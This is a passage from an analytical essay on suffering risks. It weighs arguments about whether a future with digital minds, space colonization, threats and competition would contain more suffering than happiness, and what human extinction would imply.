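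Suffering should be easier to leave out of a simulation run for its beauty. People who want to watch a simulated forest need animals that look and move convincingly, but they have no reason to simulate the animals' brains unless they insist on real inner lives. Tomasik also mentions simulated pets. An owner might want a pet that truly feels affection, but would rarely want one that suffers.

Suffering would be harder to leave out of simulated history, because fear and pain affect what people do. A simulated famine in which nobody felt hunger would be a poor guide to a real one. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor suggest that a powerful AI might simulate ancestral Earths for scientific purposes. Tomasik adds that a civilization might simulate many possible versions of its own future. Each faithful simulation of Earth's history would contain as much suffering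 as the original, so a thousand of them would meet the absolute definition of an s-risk.

Few research questions would require simulating the whole Earth in that much detail. An economic historian might need only prices and harvests, with people represented as averages. One detailed run could also supply data for many studies. Researchers would need new runs only to learn what would have happened if something had been different, though there is no obvious limit to the number of such questions.

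### Simulated battles

An army or an AI system preparing for a conflict may want to predict how an opponent will respond. Some game-playing programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of moves, partly at random, and explores the promising ones further. Tomasik imagines rival AI systems using the same method to plan wars. With ten options at each of six turns, there are a million possible sequences. If the program simulated every soldier and civilian in each sequence as a feeling mind, planning a war could cause far more suffering than fighting it.

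The planner would cause this suffering in trying to win. A planner in a hurry has little reason to spend time removing pain from a simulation, but it also has little reason to include unnecessary detail. A rough model may predict well enough whether a regiment will retreat. The risk of suffering is greater when an outcome depends on one opponent's exact choice, because accurate prediction might then require simulating something close to that opponent's mind. Tomasik thinks it quite likely that a better method will replace tree search, but doubts that planners will ever stop using simulations of some kind.

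### Digital workers

Digital workers, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz call "sentient tools", could outnumber minds in simulations because they would be useful in almost any economy. Tomasik thinks that even an AI whose only aim was to make paperclips would need intelligent and possibly sentient robots to run its factories, mines and power stations, along with scientists and engineers to design them.

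Whoever wants digital minds to work would gain from letting them suffer only if suffering improved the work or cost money to prevent. Caviola and Saad's participants gave reasons to expect digital minds to fare well and reasons to expect them to fare badly. Happier minds might be more productive, more stable or easier to sell, and digital minds might be able to modify themselves to avoid bad experiences. But developers who care only about usefulness and obedience might neglect welfare, and many minds might have monotonous tasks and no legal protection. Some participants thought training might be especially painful if it depends on sharp rewards and punishments. The median participant expected only 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur before deployment, but this short period could still matter if the experiences were intense enough.

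Even if an artificial worker could learn without pain, painless learning might cost more. Suppose a robot's task can go badly, normally or very well. To learn the task, the robot needs a gap of 2 units of feeling between a bad result and a normal one, and a gap of 3 between a normal result and a very good one. Feelings of −2, 0 and +3 provide those gaps, as do 0, +2 and +5. If all three results are equally common and the cost of a feeling is proportional to its intensity, the painful version costs 5 units for every three tasks and the painless one costs 7. Removing the pain makes the feelings 40% more expensive, but if feelings account for 5% of the robot's running costs, its total costs rise by only 2%. An owner who cares a little about the robot might pay that, while an indifferent owner would not.

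The example assumes that only the differences between feelings affect learning. Similarly, when AI developers train a system with numerical rewards, adding a constant to the reward at each step leaves the best strategy unchanged if every task takes the same number of steps. So nobody can tell from the numbers alone which reward, if any, would feel neutral.

In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, an article on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik asks whether artificial minds could run on "gradients of bliss", so that failure would just feel less wonderful than success. He says he is still very confused about why animals feel both pleasure and pain. Even if painless minds are possible in theory, he thinks our robot descendants are unlikely to be altruistic enough to build them.

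### Suffering subroutines

A suffering subroutine is a suffering part of a larger computation. Tomasik gives the example of an advanced AI that runs enormous numbers of small learning programs to solve parts of a difficult problem. If these programs work much like the processes that produce pain in human brains, they might suffer even though the larger system does not. Their suffering would serve only to make the system more efficient, and the system's owner might not know about it.

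A program that does the same job without suffering may exist, but nobody will look for it unless they suspect that the current one suffers. The replacement argument helps little here because a subroutine need not resemble a whole brain. Counting subroutines is also difficult. If a million of them each had a thousandth of a human's capacity for suffering, together they would have the capacity of 1,000 people. The survey's growth estimates exclude minds this small. One participant expected simpler minds to reach the total capacity of humanity within a year or two of first appearing.

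Althaus and Gloor concede that useful algorithms might also produce "happy subroutines". They still expect indifferent systems to do more harm than good, partly because they give at least some extra weight to suffering. They also argue that accidents are more likely to produce states people consider terrible than states people value highly, because the latter are rarer. Many people, for instance, would not care much about a few seconds of intense happiness unconnected to anyone's life or wishes. This argument works only for someone who would care much more about a few seconds of equally unconnected agony. On a symmetric view that counts every experience by its intensity and duration, the brief happiness is as good as the brief agony is bad, and the argument gives no reason to expect more of one than of the other.

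### Pain and pleasure in evolved and designed minds

Shulman's reasons for thinking that pain is stronger than pleasure in animals depend on evolution. Two are that an injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring more than a meal can increase it, and that animals cut painful events short. Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit him with another reason. An animal whose food stayed delicious forever would keep eating when it had better things to do, so evolution limits pleasure through boredom and satiety. Pain needs fewer such safeguards, because it is much harder for an animal to find a plant that relieves pain than to keep eating.

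None of this has to be true of a mind designed for a purpose other than reproduction. Shulman imagines two computing materials: "hedonium", which produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium", which does the same for pain. He calls their efficiencies H and D. By default he expects H = D, because pleasure and pain seem to place similar demands on memory, decision-making and reflection.

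Some artificial minds would inherit the evolved balance between pleasure and pain. A faithful copy of an animal or a historical person would have it, so an excess of pain in nature would also appear in accurate simulations of nature and history. Minds that engineers designed from scratch could avoid it. Machine-learning systems are harder to judge because developers train them rather than choosing every detail of how they work. A system that learns to leave bad situations quickly will spend little time in them, just as an animal does, and training might then favor strong reactions to those situations. No one knows whether such reactions would involve felt pain.

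Gwern objected in a comment on Shulman's post that pain may be physically easier to produce than pleasure. Far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, and stimulating nerves in the skin readily causes horrific pain, while intense pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman answered that evolution attached pain to damage because damage harms reproduction, and gave pain direct nerve connections because damage is easy to detect where it occurs. A designer would not have to copy either arrangement. Another comment argued that a mind with goals in the outside world can be satisfied only in the few states of the world that meet those goals. This is a good objection for minds whose happiness depends on achieving their goals, but hedonium's happiness would not.

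The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* criticizes Shulman for assuming symmetry without arguing for it. It raises the possibility that animals pursue food and mates to relieve cravings, not to gain something positive. If so, the best possible state may be complete contentment, with no pleasure beyond it. Hedonium would then have no positive value, and any suffering would make a future net negative. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017), who also replied to Shulman, accepts that beings could feel more pleasure and more pain than humans can. But he stresses, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's account, that energy efficiency is different from intensity. The most efficient pleasure might be very mild. This would matter to someone who thinks that only intense happiness can make up for torture, though not to someone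 who simply adds up pleasure and pain.

Shulman suspects that people who had experienced both extreme pleasure and extreme suffering would give suffering less extra weight than many people do now. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that people are as unfamiliar with the worst suffering as with the greatest pleasure. It cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of unusually intense bliss but denies that pleasure has positive value. One person's testimony is weak evidence, and we cannot infer from it how someone would judge pleasures beyond the human range. Shulman's prediction also lacks direct evidence.

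The Center for Reducing Suffering raises a more practical objection based on competition. Disproportionately intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete. If future minds also have to compete, the most strongly motivated ones might win, and intense suffering might be part of what motivates them. Designers could avoid the evolved imbalance, as Shulman argues, but competition might reproduce it without any designer choosing it.

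### How far a little concern would go

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even a little concern for digital workers could greatly reduce their suffering, because owners could probably prevent most of it while keeping most of the productivity. They also argue that minds created for happiness would produce far more of it per unit of resources than workers would produce as a by-product. In humans, for example, only about 20% of the body's energy goes to the brain, only part of that supports conscious experience, and peak experiences make up only a small part of conscious experience.

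Suppose a civilization has 100 units of computing. Ninety produce no experience, nine run workers whose lives are worth −1 per unit, and one runs contented minds worth +5. The total is −9 + 5, or −4. If the civilization moves 0.1 of the ninety units to minds built for bliss, worth +1,000 per unit, the total rises to +96. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the total is still positive, at +15, but if it counts a hundred times as much, the total is −795. If the civilization instead used the 0.1 units for minds built to suffer, whether from malice or to carry out a threat, at −1,000 per unit, the total would be −104 with suffering and happiness weighted equally.

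Creating bliss helps only on the view that happiness can outweigh suffering at a moderate rate. On a lexical view, where no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, people would have to prevent extreme suffering wherever it might occur. Even preventing 99.9% of it could leave a great deal. If a civilization would otherwise contain as much extreme suffering as 38 billion Earths, it would still contain as much as 38 million Earths.

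Factory farming is a reason to doubt that slight concern for digital minds would be enough to protect them. Most farmed animals live on factory farms, even though people in many countries say they care about these animals' well-being. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note, however, that the data are limited and that indirect questioning suggests the concern may be much weaker. The comparison may be too pessimistic if changing software can improve a digital mind's life at lower cost than extra space improves a hen's. It may also be too optimistic, because nobody can reliably tell whether a program is suffering, while most people can tell that an injured hen is. Caviola and Saad's participants expected the public to significantly underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare, though they thought moderate support for basic protection from harm might emerge within a decade.

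Fifty-two participants in a survey by Caviola and Saad rated what digital minds' combined welfare would be ten years after the first one appears, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The median was 5 and the mean 4.4, but 20% expected a negative total. These answers are mild evidence against pessimism about the first decade, but we can infer little from them about a civilization that runs minds for millions of years. A seven-point scale also cannot show whether the bad outcomes would be a little worse than nothing or bad enough to outweigh all the good ones.

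Competition could also keep a civilization from devoting many resources to bliss. A commenter on Shulman's post argued that groups that devote their resources to hedonium would lose ground to groups that use everything to survive and expand. Open competition might therefore leave little hedonium or dolorium, and the value of the future would depend mainly on how ordinary working minds feel. In the example above, removing the blissful minds returns the total to −4. If the workers' lives were worth +1 per unit instead of −1, the total would be +14.

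## Whether future powers will be kind, indifferent or cruel

If ordinary working minds have slightly bad lives, a future full of them is net negative unless someone adds enough happiness to make up for it. The main reply to pessimists is that someone probably will. This only requires that the people or machines in charge try to produce good things far more often than bad ones, and that the results of deliberate effort outweigh those of carelessness. MacAskill relies on this asymmetry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in a chapter on whether the future will be good or bad. He argues that people often do something because it is good, but rarely just because it is bad.

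### Parallel, orthogonal and opposed

Brauner and Grosse-Holz work the reply out in detail, starting with the difference between wanting something for oneself and wanting the world to be a certain way. A soldier who wants the enemy dead in order to take their land wants a gain for his own side, while one who hates the enemy enough to want them dead for no gain has an "other-regarding" preference. Such preferences can be kind, cruel or neither, as with a taste for symmetrical gardens. These preferences matter because most future minds may be powerless, and their lives would then depend largely on what the powerful want for them.

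Brauner and Grosse-Holz then compare the other-regarding preferences of future agents with those we would have after long, well-informed reflection. The two sets are parallel if future agents value exactly what we do, opposed ("anti-parallel" in their terms) if future agents value exactly what we disvalue, and orthogonal if each side is indifferent to what the other cares about. The usual example of an orthogonal agent is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It is indifferent to flourishing lives rather than hostile to them.

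The argument then goes as follows.

1. Future agents will have much more powerful tools than ours, so the world will increasingly be the way they want it.
2. Agents who reflect on their values will do so with more intelligence, knowledge and time than we have, and will tend toward conclusions we would also reach.
3. Agents who don't reflect, or whose values drift at random, will probably end up orthogonal to us, because there are vastly more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite.
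4. Future agents will therefore spend more resources on creating what we value than on creating what we abhor.
5. Orthogonal agents may do harm by accident, but a unit of resources spent on producing value or disvalue deliberately has a much larger effect than a unit that does so as a by-product.
6. The expected value of a future with humanity is therefore positive.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this holds on most welfare-based moral views, though not an overwhelming majority, and fails on views that give suffering a lot of extra weight. It doesn't require most futures to be good. In a bad future, most resources go to things we don't care about either way, so they expect its value to be much closer to zero than a good future's.

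The third step applies better to a paperclip maximizer than to our own descendants. An agent with random preferences would be extremely unlikely to care about suffering at all, let alone to want more of it. But people already care about other minds, so a wish to punish or take revenge is enough to make them want suffering. Showing that few of our descendants would want it therefore requires evidence about humans, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer some in an appendix. Most people would prefer everyone to be happy, other things being equal, while few have a general preference for suffering. Societies make rules against hurting people but hardly ever against helping them. The authors admit that all this is hard to quantify.

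The second step depends on who "we" are. Someone who believes, after careful thought, that no happiness can outweigh torture gains little from successors who reflect carefully and conclude that it can. DiGiovanni expects the biases that favor symmetric intuitions today to be common in any civilization that survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that people with unusual values have less reason to be reassured, but add that agents whose concerns merely differ can often strike bargains. Two agents with exactly opposite aims couldn't do this, but a conservationist wants ecosystems to continue and also doesn't want animals to suffer, so she and someone who wants to end wild animal suffering might both accept a nature with the pain engineered out.

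Future powers may also act without stopping to reflect on whether what they do is right. *The case for trying to make good futures better* points out that nobody held a moral consultation before building the first factory farm, and doubts that the world would listen if a superintelligent AI declared meat-eating terrible. People might settle space and do things they cannot undo before such an AI exists.

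### How much deliberate kindness is enough

The researcher Paul Christiano states the fifth step as a general claim. He thinks the goodness of a world depends mostly on how much explicit effort goes into making it good, even when that effort is a small part of the total. He also expects altruistic values to have much more influence in the future than they do today.

Suppose a civilization spends a share a of its resources on deliberately creating good experiences, worth G per unit, and a share b on deliberately creating bad ones, worth −B per unit. Another share c causes suffering as a by-product, worth −H per unit. If suffering carries a weight of w, the total is

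aG − w(bB + cH).

Christiano in effect claims that G is far larger than H. Suppose G is 1,000 times H, nobody is deliberately cruel, and a tenth of all resources cause suffering by accident. The total is then positive if more than 0.01% of resources are deliberately used for good. If suffering is given 10 times the weight, the threshold rises to 0.1%.

A little cruelty changes this more than a lot of carelessness does, because a cruel agent can be as efficient as a kind one. DiGiovanni quotes a rough estimate by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, which assumes that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to anti-altruistic ones. He considers 10 to 1 the most optimistic ratio anyone could justify. The table uses the same accidental harm as the last example, sets B equal to G, and shows the share of resources that must go to deliberate good for the total to be positive.

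| Weight on suffering | Kind spending 40 times cruel spending | Kind spending 10 times cruel spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010% | 0.011% |
| 4 | 0.044% | 0.067% |
| 10 | 0.13% | No share is enough |
| 40 | No share is enough | No share is enough |

Whether the ratio is 40 or 10 hardly matters on a symmetric view, but for someone who gives suffering a weight between 10 and 40, it decides whether the future is good. Nobody has measured this ratio. DiGiovanni's main reason for lowering it is that well-meaning people may still increase suffering, for instance by creating as many new lives as they can and regarding that as a gift.

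### Harm without hatred

Factory farming and slavery are the standard examples of vast harm that people did without wanting anyone to suffer. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, traces suffering to four sources: sadism, ideologies whose followers believe they are doing right, nature, and the pursuit of some good with the least effort. He puts factory farming under the last, and he thinks people would choose the same meat without the suffering if it took no more effort. Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely agree, writing that humans cause suffering mostly because they are indifferent or lazy. They cite slavery, factory farming and wars of conquest as cases in which the harm from side effects outweighed the good of the intended effects.

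Better information doesn't reliably make people care. Tomasik observes that many brilliant people know what eating meat does to animals but don't care enough to stop, and he sees no reason why a superintelligence would be different. The optimists' second step is therefore weaker than it looks, because future powers could be wiser than we are and still not care.

Both sides appeal to history. Optimists point to a long decline in violence and cruelty, and to moral concern that widened from the tribe to the nation and then, at least in principle, to everyone. Pessimists answer, as DiGiovanni does, that someone who saw this progress in 1921 and predicted that humans would cause less suffering over the next century would have been badly wrong, because industrial animal farming was about to grow enormously. Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about the future, but their *No Easy Eutopia* (2025)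 gives the pessimists some support. They write that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid a moral catastrophe, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims did not see it as wrong. They also think that animal farming may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world today may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

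The two readings are more compatible than they first appear. Violence has fallen mainly against beings who can fight back, bargain, vote or testify, and not against animals, who can do none of these things. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, which studies how moral concern expands, makes a related point in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), where he doubts that the expected value of humanity's expansion is highly positive. He argues that the beings who can suffer may not be the ones who hold power, and that optimistic arguments tend to be about those in power. The abolition of slavery is partly a counterexample, because many abolitionists had nothing to gain from it, but enslaved people could also rebel, escape and write about what had happened to them. Digital workers might also be able to speak for themselves, if their owners allowed it.

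Gottlieb expects technology to remove some of the suffering that people cause as a by-product of pursuing other goals. For instance, raising cows in a space colony would be so impractical that colonists would have a strong reason to perfect laboratory-grown meat. This is plausible for meat but weaker as a general forecast, because factory farming is itself a technology that people developed to get what they wanted more cheaply. Future technologies may also cause new kinds of suffering while ending existing ones.

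None of this settles the fifth step. Today's by-products can outweigh today's deliberate altruism because nobody yet knows how to build a mind for happiness, so a unit of altruistic effort achieves little. Christiano's claim is about a time when it achieves much more. Factory farming is evidence that the powerful may let a large share of resources cause suffering (c in the formula) and that very few of them may use any resources to help (a), but it isn't evidence about how large G could become. An optimist can therefore accept the pessimist's account of history and still expect a thousandth of the future's resources to be enough to outweigh the suffering.

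The optimist's argument depends on that thousandth being used as its owners intend. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention the objection that economic and political systems determine many large decisions today, often with results that few individuals want. They expect future agents to have better ways of settling disagreements. If Brauner and Grosse-Holz are wrong, the future could be orthogonal to our values even if nearly everyone in it is kind.

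### Whether kind values survive competition

A kind civilization might not stay kind. One explanation of why humans care about others is that in small tribes, helping usually benefited relatives or people who would return the favor. Working out when it would was difficult, so genes for simply enjoying being helpful spread. A far-sighted planner doesn't need that enjoyment, because it can calculate when cooperation benefits it and help exactly that much. Brauner and Grosse-Holz take seriously the fear that selection could then remove altruism and leave only the desire for more power. They cite a 2004 paper by Bostrom on how unchecked evolution, combined with new technology, might produce a future containing very little that we would value.

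Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor raised a similar worry in 2017, that evolutionary and competitive pressures may push civilization in directions that are effectively random with respect to human values. Since only a small range of outcomes satisfies those values, random changes will tend to be for the worse. Digital minds could drift especially fast because their designs can vary more than human brains, which are much the same across different cultures.

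Christiano replies that selection favors patience over selfishness. Altruists who think only about this year give their resources away and lose ground to people who invest, but altruists who think in millions of years also invest everything, build up power, join others in restraining aggressive expansion, and create good things later, when there is nothing left to compete for. Until then they behave just as selfish expanders would, so competition doesn't weed them out. For the same reason, groups that want to devote resources to bliss need not lose to groups that devote everything to growth, as long as they are willing to postpone the bliss.

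Carl Shulman adds that altruists would be only slightly disadvantaged in a race to settle space. A rough calculation suggests why a small handicap would matter less in that race than in economic growth. If two economies start out equal and grow at 2% and 1.9% a year for 10,000 years, the faster one ends up about 18,000 times as large as the other. But expansion through space can't remain exponential, because no ship travels faster than light. A group that spreads outward 1% more slowly than its rival reaches about 3% less volume in the same time. The handicap therefore stays small unless whoever arrives first can shut everyone else out.

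Tomasik accepts the logic but doubts that very patient altruists will beat corporations and governments that plan over the medium term. He says humane values have only mild control today, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. DiGiovanni objects that patient agents need not be kind. A paperclip maximizer is patient, and a dictator who expects to live forever could be too. Selection for patience therefore removes one reason to expect kind values to disappear, but gives no reason to expect them to spread. It preserves whatever mixture of values the patient agents had when the competition began.

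Competition might also stop, because a single world order, or any arrangement strong enough to prevent a race, could protect its values from selection indefinitely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future generations would probably coordinate in this way if the losses from competition threatened to be large. That would preserve the values of whoever set up the arrangement, which is reassuring only if those people are decent.

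### When good things are harder to make than bad ones

Many people who want humanity to survive believe that value is complex. They think a good world needs happiness, but also freedom, knowledge, friendship, variety and perhaps much else, and that a world lacking one of these loses most of its value. They would refuse to spend their lives plugged into Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which supplies whatever pleasant experiences its user wants. DiGiovanni argues that this belief is hard to reconcile with the hope that a little deliberate effort will make the future good. If value is complex, producing it could take many orders of magnitude more resources than producing simple pleasure.

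Pain seems to have no such requirements. Isolation or humiliation can make it worse, but it is terrible without them. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of intense, mindless pleasure with a world of intense physical pain. He thinks the first may be good but is surely not very good, while the second is very bad, vastly worse than nothing.

In the formula, complexity lowers G but doesn't change B or H. Suppose G falls from 1,000 times H to the same size as H. If nobody is deliberately cruel and a tenth of resources cause accidental suffering, the share that must go to deliberate good rises from 0.01% to 10%, even on a symmetric view. Cruelty becomes a far bigger problem, because if suffering takes no more resources to produce than before, kind agents must use more than 1,000 times the resources that cruel agents use. Neither ratio in the table is close to that.

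The complexity of value, by itself, only lowers a future's value toward zero. A galaxy of contented but pointless lives may be a terrible waste, but it is no worse than an empty one. An imperfect future is net negative only if it also contains a good deal of suffering, so the argument also needs suffering that arises as a by-product or from cruelty. DiGiovanni allows that the expected value could still be positive if the rare ideal futures are good enough. The argument doesn't apply to hedonists, for whom pleasure is as simple as pain. It is most awkward for someone who rejects the experience machine and regards simple agony as a great evil, but still counts on mass-produced bliss to outweigh the suffering.

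### Cruel rulers

The optimists' evidence that cruelty is rare concerns people in general, but one person may end up with most of the power. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann examined this danger in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020). They use "malevolent" for people who score high on traits such as psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, and they cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as probable examples. Such people are often drawn to power and ruthless in getting it.

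If one person in 100 were malevolent, and malevolent people were ten times as likely as others to become rulers, about 9% of rulers would be malevolent. These figures are invented, but any tendency of this kind makes the average person a poor guide to the average ruler. Until now, dictators have eventually died, and their successors have usually undone part of what they did. A ruler whose life could be extended indefinitely, or who left machines to enforce his wishes, might never be replaced.

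Malevolent rulers are not necessarily opposed to us in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's sense. Most tyrants wanted power, glory or obedience, and killed people who got in the way. A tyrant who settled a galaxy for his own glory might fill it with monuments without feeling any need to create victims. Sadistic and vengeful rulers are exceptions, and a sadist who controlled a trillionth of a galaxy's energy could still cause more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Malevolence therefore supports the claim that survival makes astronomical suffering more likely, whether or not it is common enough to make the future net negative.

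### Threats

Agents who don't want suffering could also create it on purpose. If one power cares about suffering and another doesn't, the second can threaten to cause enormous amounts of it unless the first gives in to its demands. This weakens the fourth step of the optimists' argument, because the threat doesn't require anyone to have opposed values. The threat works on altruists because they care about suffering, so a world with more altruists has more potential targets.

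Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such threats to use few resources, because refusing to cooperate is bad for everyone and advanced civilizations will have good tools for reaching agreements. Even agents who care nothing for each other may prefer a deal to a war. DiGiovanni answers that game theory offers several explanations for why rational parties still forgo large gains from trade. For example, they may be unable to verify what the other side wants or to commit to a promise.

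A power might demand 10 units of resources and threaten to use 1 unit to create suffering if its target refuses. If q is the probability that the target gives in, the expected gain is 10q − (1 − q), which is positive whenever q is greater than about 9%. A threat that fails nine times out of ten is therefore still worth making, even though most such threats would end up being carried out. The calculation assumes that the threatener would follow through, which uses resources and gains it nothing except a reputation. A target that is known never to give in can make q zero, which removes the reason to threaten it. How much suffering threats would cause depends on whether future altruists can make such a refusal credible before anyone tests it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organization Forethought, lists threats as a separate problem for the hope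 that trade between people with different values will produce a very good future.

### War between distant colonies

Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in a 2018 paper that settling space would lead to permanent conflict. As people spread out and modify themselves, they will turn into many species with different minds, religions and political traditions. No common government can hold them together over such distances. Like Thomas Hobbes's people without a sovereign, the colonies will all have reason to fear each other, and they will have weapons far more destructive than ours. Torres thinks these civilizations will live in constant anxiety when they aren't fighting. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about the paper, quotes its conclusion that every second of delay in colonization is "immensely desirable".

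The claim about government has some historical support. Gottlieb reports an estimate by Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a state cannot hold together if messages take more than about three months to travel one way. Mars is well within that limit. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, so a question and its answer would take more than eight years. Even a ship travelling 50% faster than light would need about 32 months for a one-way trip.

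In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Cirkovic (2018) replied to Torres in detail. His best argument is that the distances that make a common government impossible also make conquest impractical. An attacking fleet would need huge resources and would cross interstellar space slowly, while the defenders would know the area and could concentrate their forces. They could also destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Anyone who wants resources can find billions of undefended stars instead, and a movement that wants converts can send radio messages, which takes fewer resources than sending an army.

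He also objects to Torres's mention of weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. The calculation rules out that weapon, but Torres's argument doesn't depend on it, because a weapon that can wreck one inhabited planet is enough to make its neighbors afraid.

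Cirkovic is less persuasive on motives. He argues that aggression is a product of natural selection and that "postbiological" minds, which no longer evolve by competing to reproduce, will not be aggressive. But Hobbes thought that people also fight out of fear. Two peaceful colonies that cannot verify each other's intentions may each be tempted to strike first. Elsewhere, Cirkovic expects competition to continue. He says that an agent that wants to build spaceships would quickly defeat one that wants to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. If so, selection would still favor whoever expands best, with no assurance that the winners will be gentle.

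Cirkovic writes that delays of years or decades in governing are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Kohler's figure of three months, drawn from actual empires, contradicts this unless longer lives make people proportionally more patient with their rulers. Cirkovic makes a stronger point when he objects that Torres treats a base on Mars and a settlement in another galaxy as the same thing. Most of the dangers Torres describes lie in the remote future, and many, such as radical differences between kinds of minds, could arise on Earth without colonization. Enemies on a single planet would also be much easier to reach. Cirkovic adds that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity, so a world government powerful enough to prevent diversity might cause more suffering than the diversity would.

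Even if Torres is right about the wars, they might not make the future net negative. A war that kills everyone on a planet ends bad lives as well as good ones, and a planet that stays empty afterward adds neither happiness nor suffering. Perpetual hostility does slower damage by diverting resources from creating good lives to building defenses, rewarding ruthless leaders, and giving each side a motive to make the threats described above. Torres also argues that, with so many future beings, someone will run simulations full of agony. Cirkovic objects that this leaves out the happy simulations. The objection is fair if the question is whether the future is good on balance, but it doesn't answer the narrower claim that expansion makes astronomical suffering more likely, which requires only that someone run the agonizing simulations.

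### Futures worth less than nothing

The *Better Futures* essays argue that most surviving futures will fall far short of the best ones. MacAskill treats the value of the future as the product of the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century and the average value of the future if it does. He puts the probability above 80% and the average value below 10% of the best feasible future. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much.

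The low average that makes improvement so attractive also leaves less margin above zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as a product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors could include happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five of them, the average future is worth about 0.03, and even a future in the top thousandth is worth only about 0.48. Extinction is worth 0, and a product of positive numbers can't be negative, so the model excludes futures worse than extinction. That is reasonable in essays about how to make good futures better, but it means one can't use the model to show that survival is good.

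Suppose every future also contains suffering worth −0.01 on the same scale. About half of all futures would then be worse than nothing, although the average would still be positive, at about +0.02. If suffering counted four times as much, the average would fall to about −0.01. In a footnote, MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty about which moral view is right, bads such as suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much as goods. He still suspects, though he is far from certain, that working toward very good futures is generally more important than preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods.

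The essays can give a low score to a very good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term *common-sense utopia* for a peaceful future with a hundred billion free and very happy people. If value keeps growing with the resources a civilization uses, this future might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a reminder that such a "near-zero" future could still be wildly better than the present world. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that from some suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems might be a catastrophe no matter how people divide them.

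*The case for trying to make good futures better* uses a simpler model. It gives surviving humanity a 10% chance of a near-best future, worth 1, and values the other 90% of futures at 0.01 each, for an average of 0.109. The average would be negative only if those other futures were worth less than about −0.11 each, which is about a ninth as bad as a near-best future is good. For someone who gives suffering ten times the weight, about a tenth as much net suffering in those futures would make the average negative. If Christiano is right about deliberate effort, careless civilizations will rarely produce even that much, but civilizations that carry out threats or obey a sadist could produce far more.

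## What would happen if humanity died out

Even if futures in which humanity survives are bad on average, extinction is not necessarily better. The comparison also depends on what happens after extinction, which has a value of zero in most of the calculations so far. That value is right if the universe stays empty, but other beings may colonize space if humans don't, and the universe may already contain suffering that a surviving civilization could relieve. Someone who expects a terrible human future could then still have reason to prevent extinction.

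In the worked example where surviving futures are worth −110.9 on average, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point lowers expected value by 1.1 if the future after extinction is worth 0. If the future after extinction is worth −150, the same change raises expected value by 0.39. In the optimist's case, where surviving futures are worth +39.1 on average, survival becomes a loss if humanity's successors would create a future worth more than that.

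### How much worse others would have to be

Suppose that human colonization would do a net harm of h. If humanity dies out, others colonize the same region with probability p and do x times as much harm. Survival is then worth −h, and extinction is worth −pxh. Survival is better when −h is greater than −pxh, which simplifies to

x > 1/p.

DiGiovanni uses this condition in his reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. If others are certain to come, they need only be slightly more harmful than humans for a pessimist to have reason to prefer human survival. If the probability p that they come is 0.5, they must be more than twice as harmful, and if p is 0.1, more than ten times. Since p cannot exceed 1, a pessimist who thinks that others would do no more harm than humans has no reason to prefer human survival because of them.

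Later colonizers would also reach less of the universe, because its expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies out of range. Lowering p accounts for this. For example, a 60% chance of colonizers who reach half as much space is equivalent to a p of 0.3, so they would have to be more than 3.3 times as harmful as humans per unit of space.

### Another species on Earth

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think some life on Earth would probably survive human extinction, unless the cause was a cosmic catastrophe, certain kinds of nanotechnology or a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours). Another species might then develop technology and eventually colonize space. It would have plenty of time. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate that Earth will stay habitable to complex life for about 1.1 billion more years.

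Whether another technological species would have time to evolve after humanity died out depends on how hard the last steps of evolution are. If the surviving animals would take 100 million years on average to produce one, with the same chance in every year, one is almost certain to appear within 1.1 billion years. If the average wait is 10 billion years, the chance is about 10%. We can't tell from Earth's history which figure is closer, because technology has appeared here only once, and nobody could have asked the question if it hadn't.

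The forum post *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* suggests that life may tend to become more intelligent over time. If so, human extinction might only delay space colonization from Earth. This is plausible after a pandemic that kills only humans, but much less plausible after a disaster that leaves only microbes, because evolution would have to repeat many more steps.

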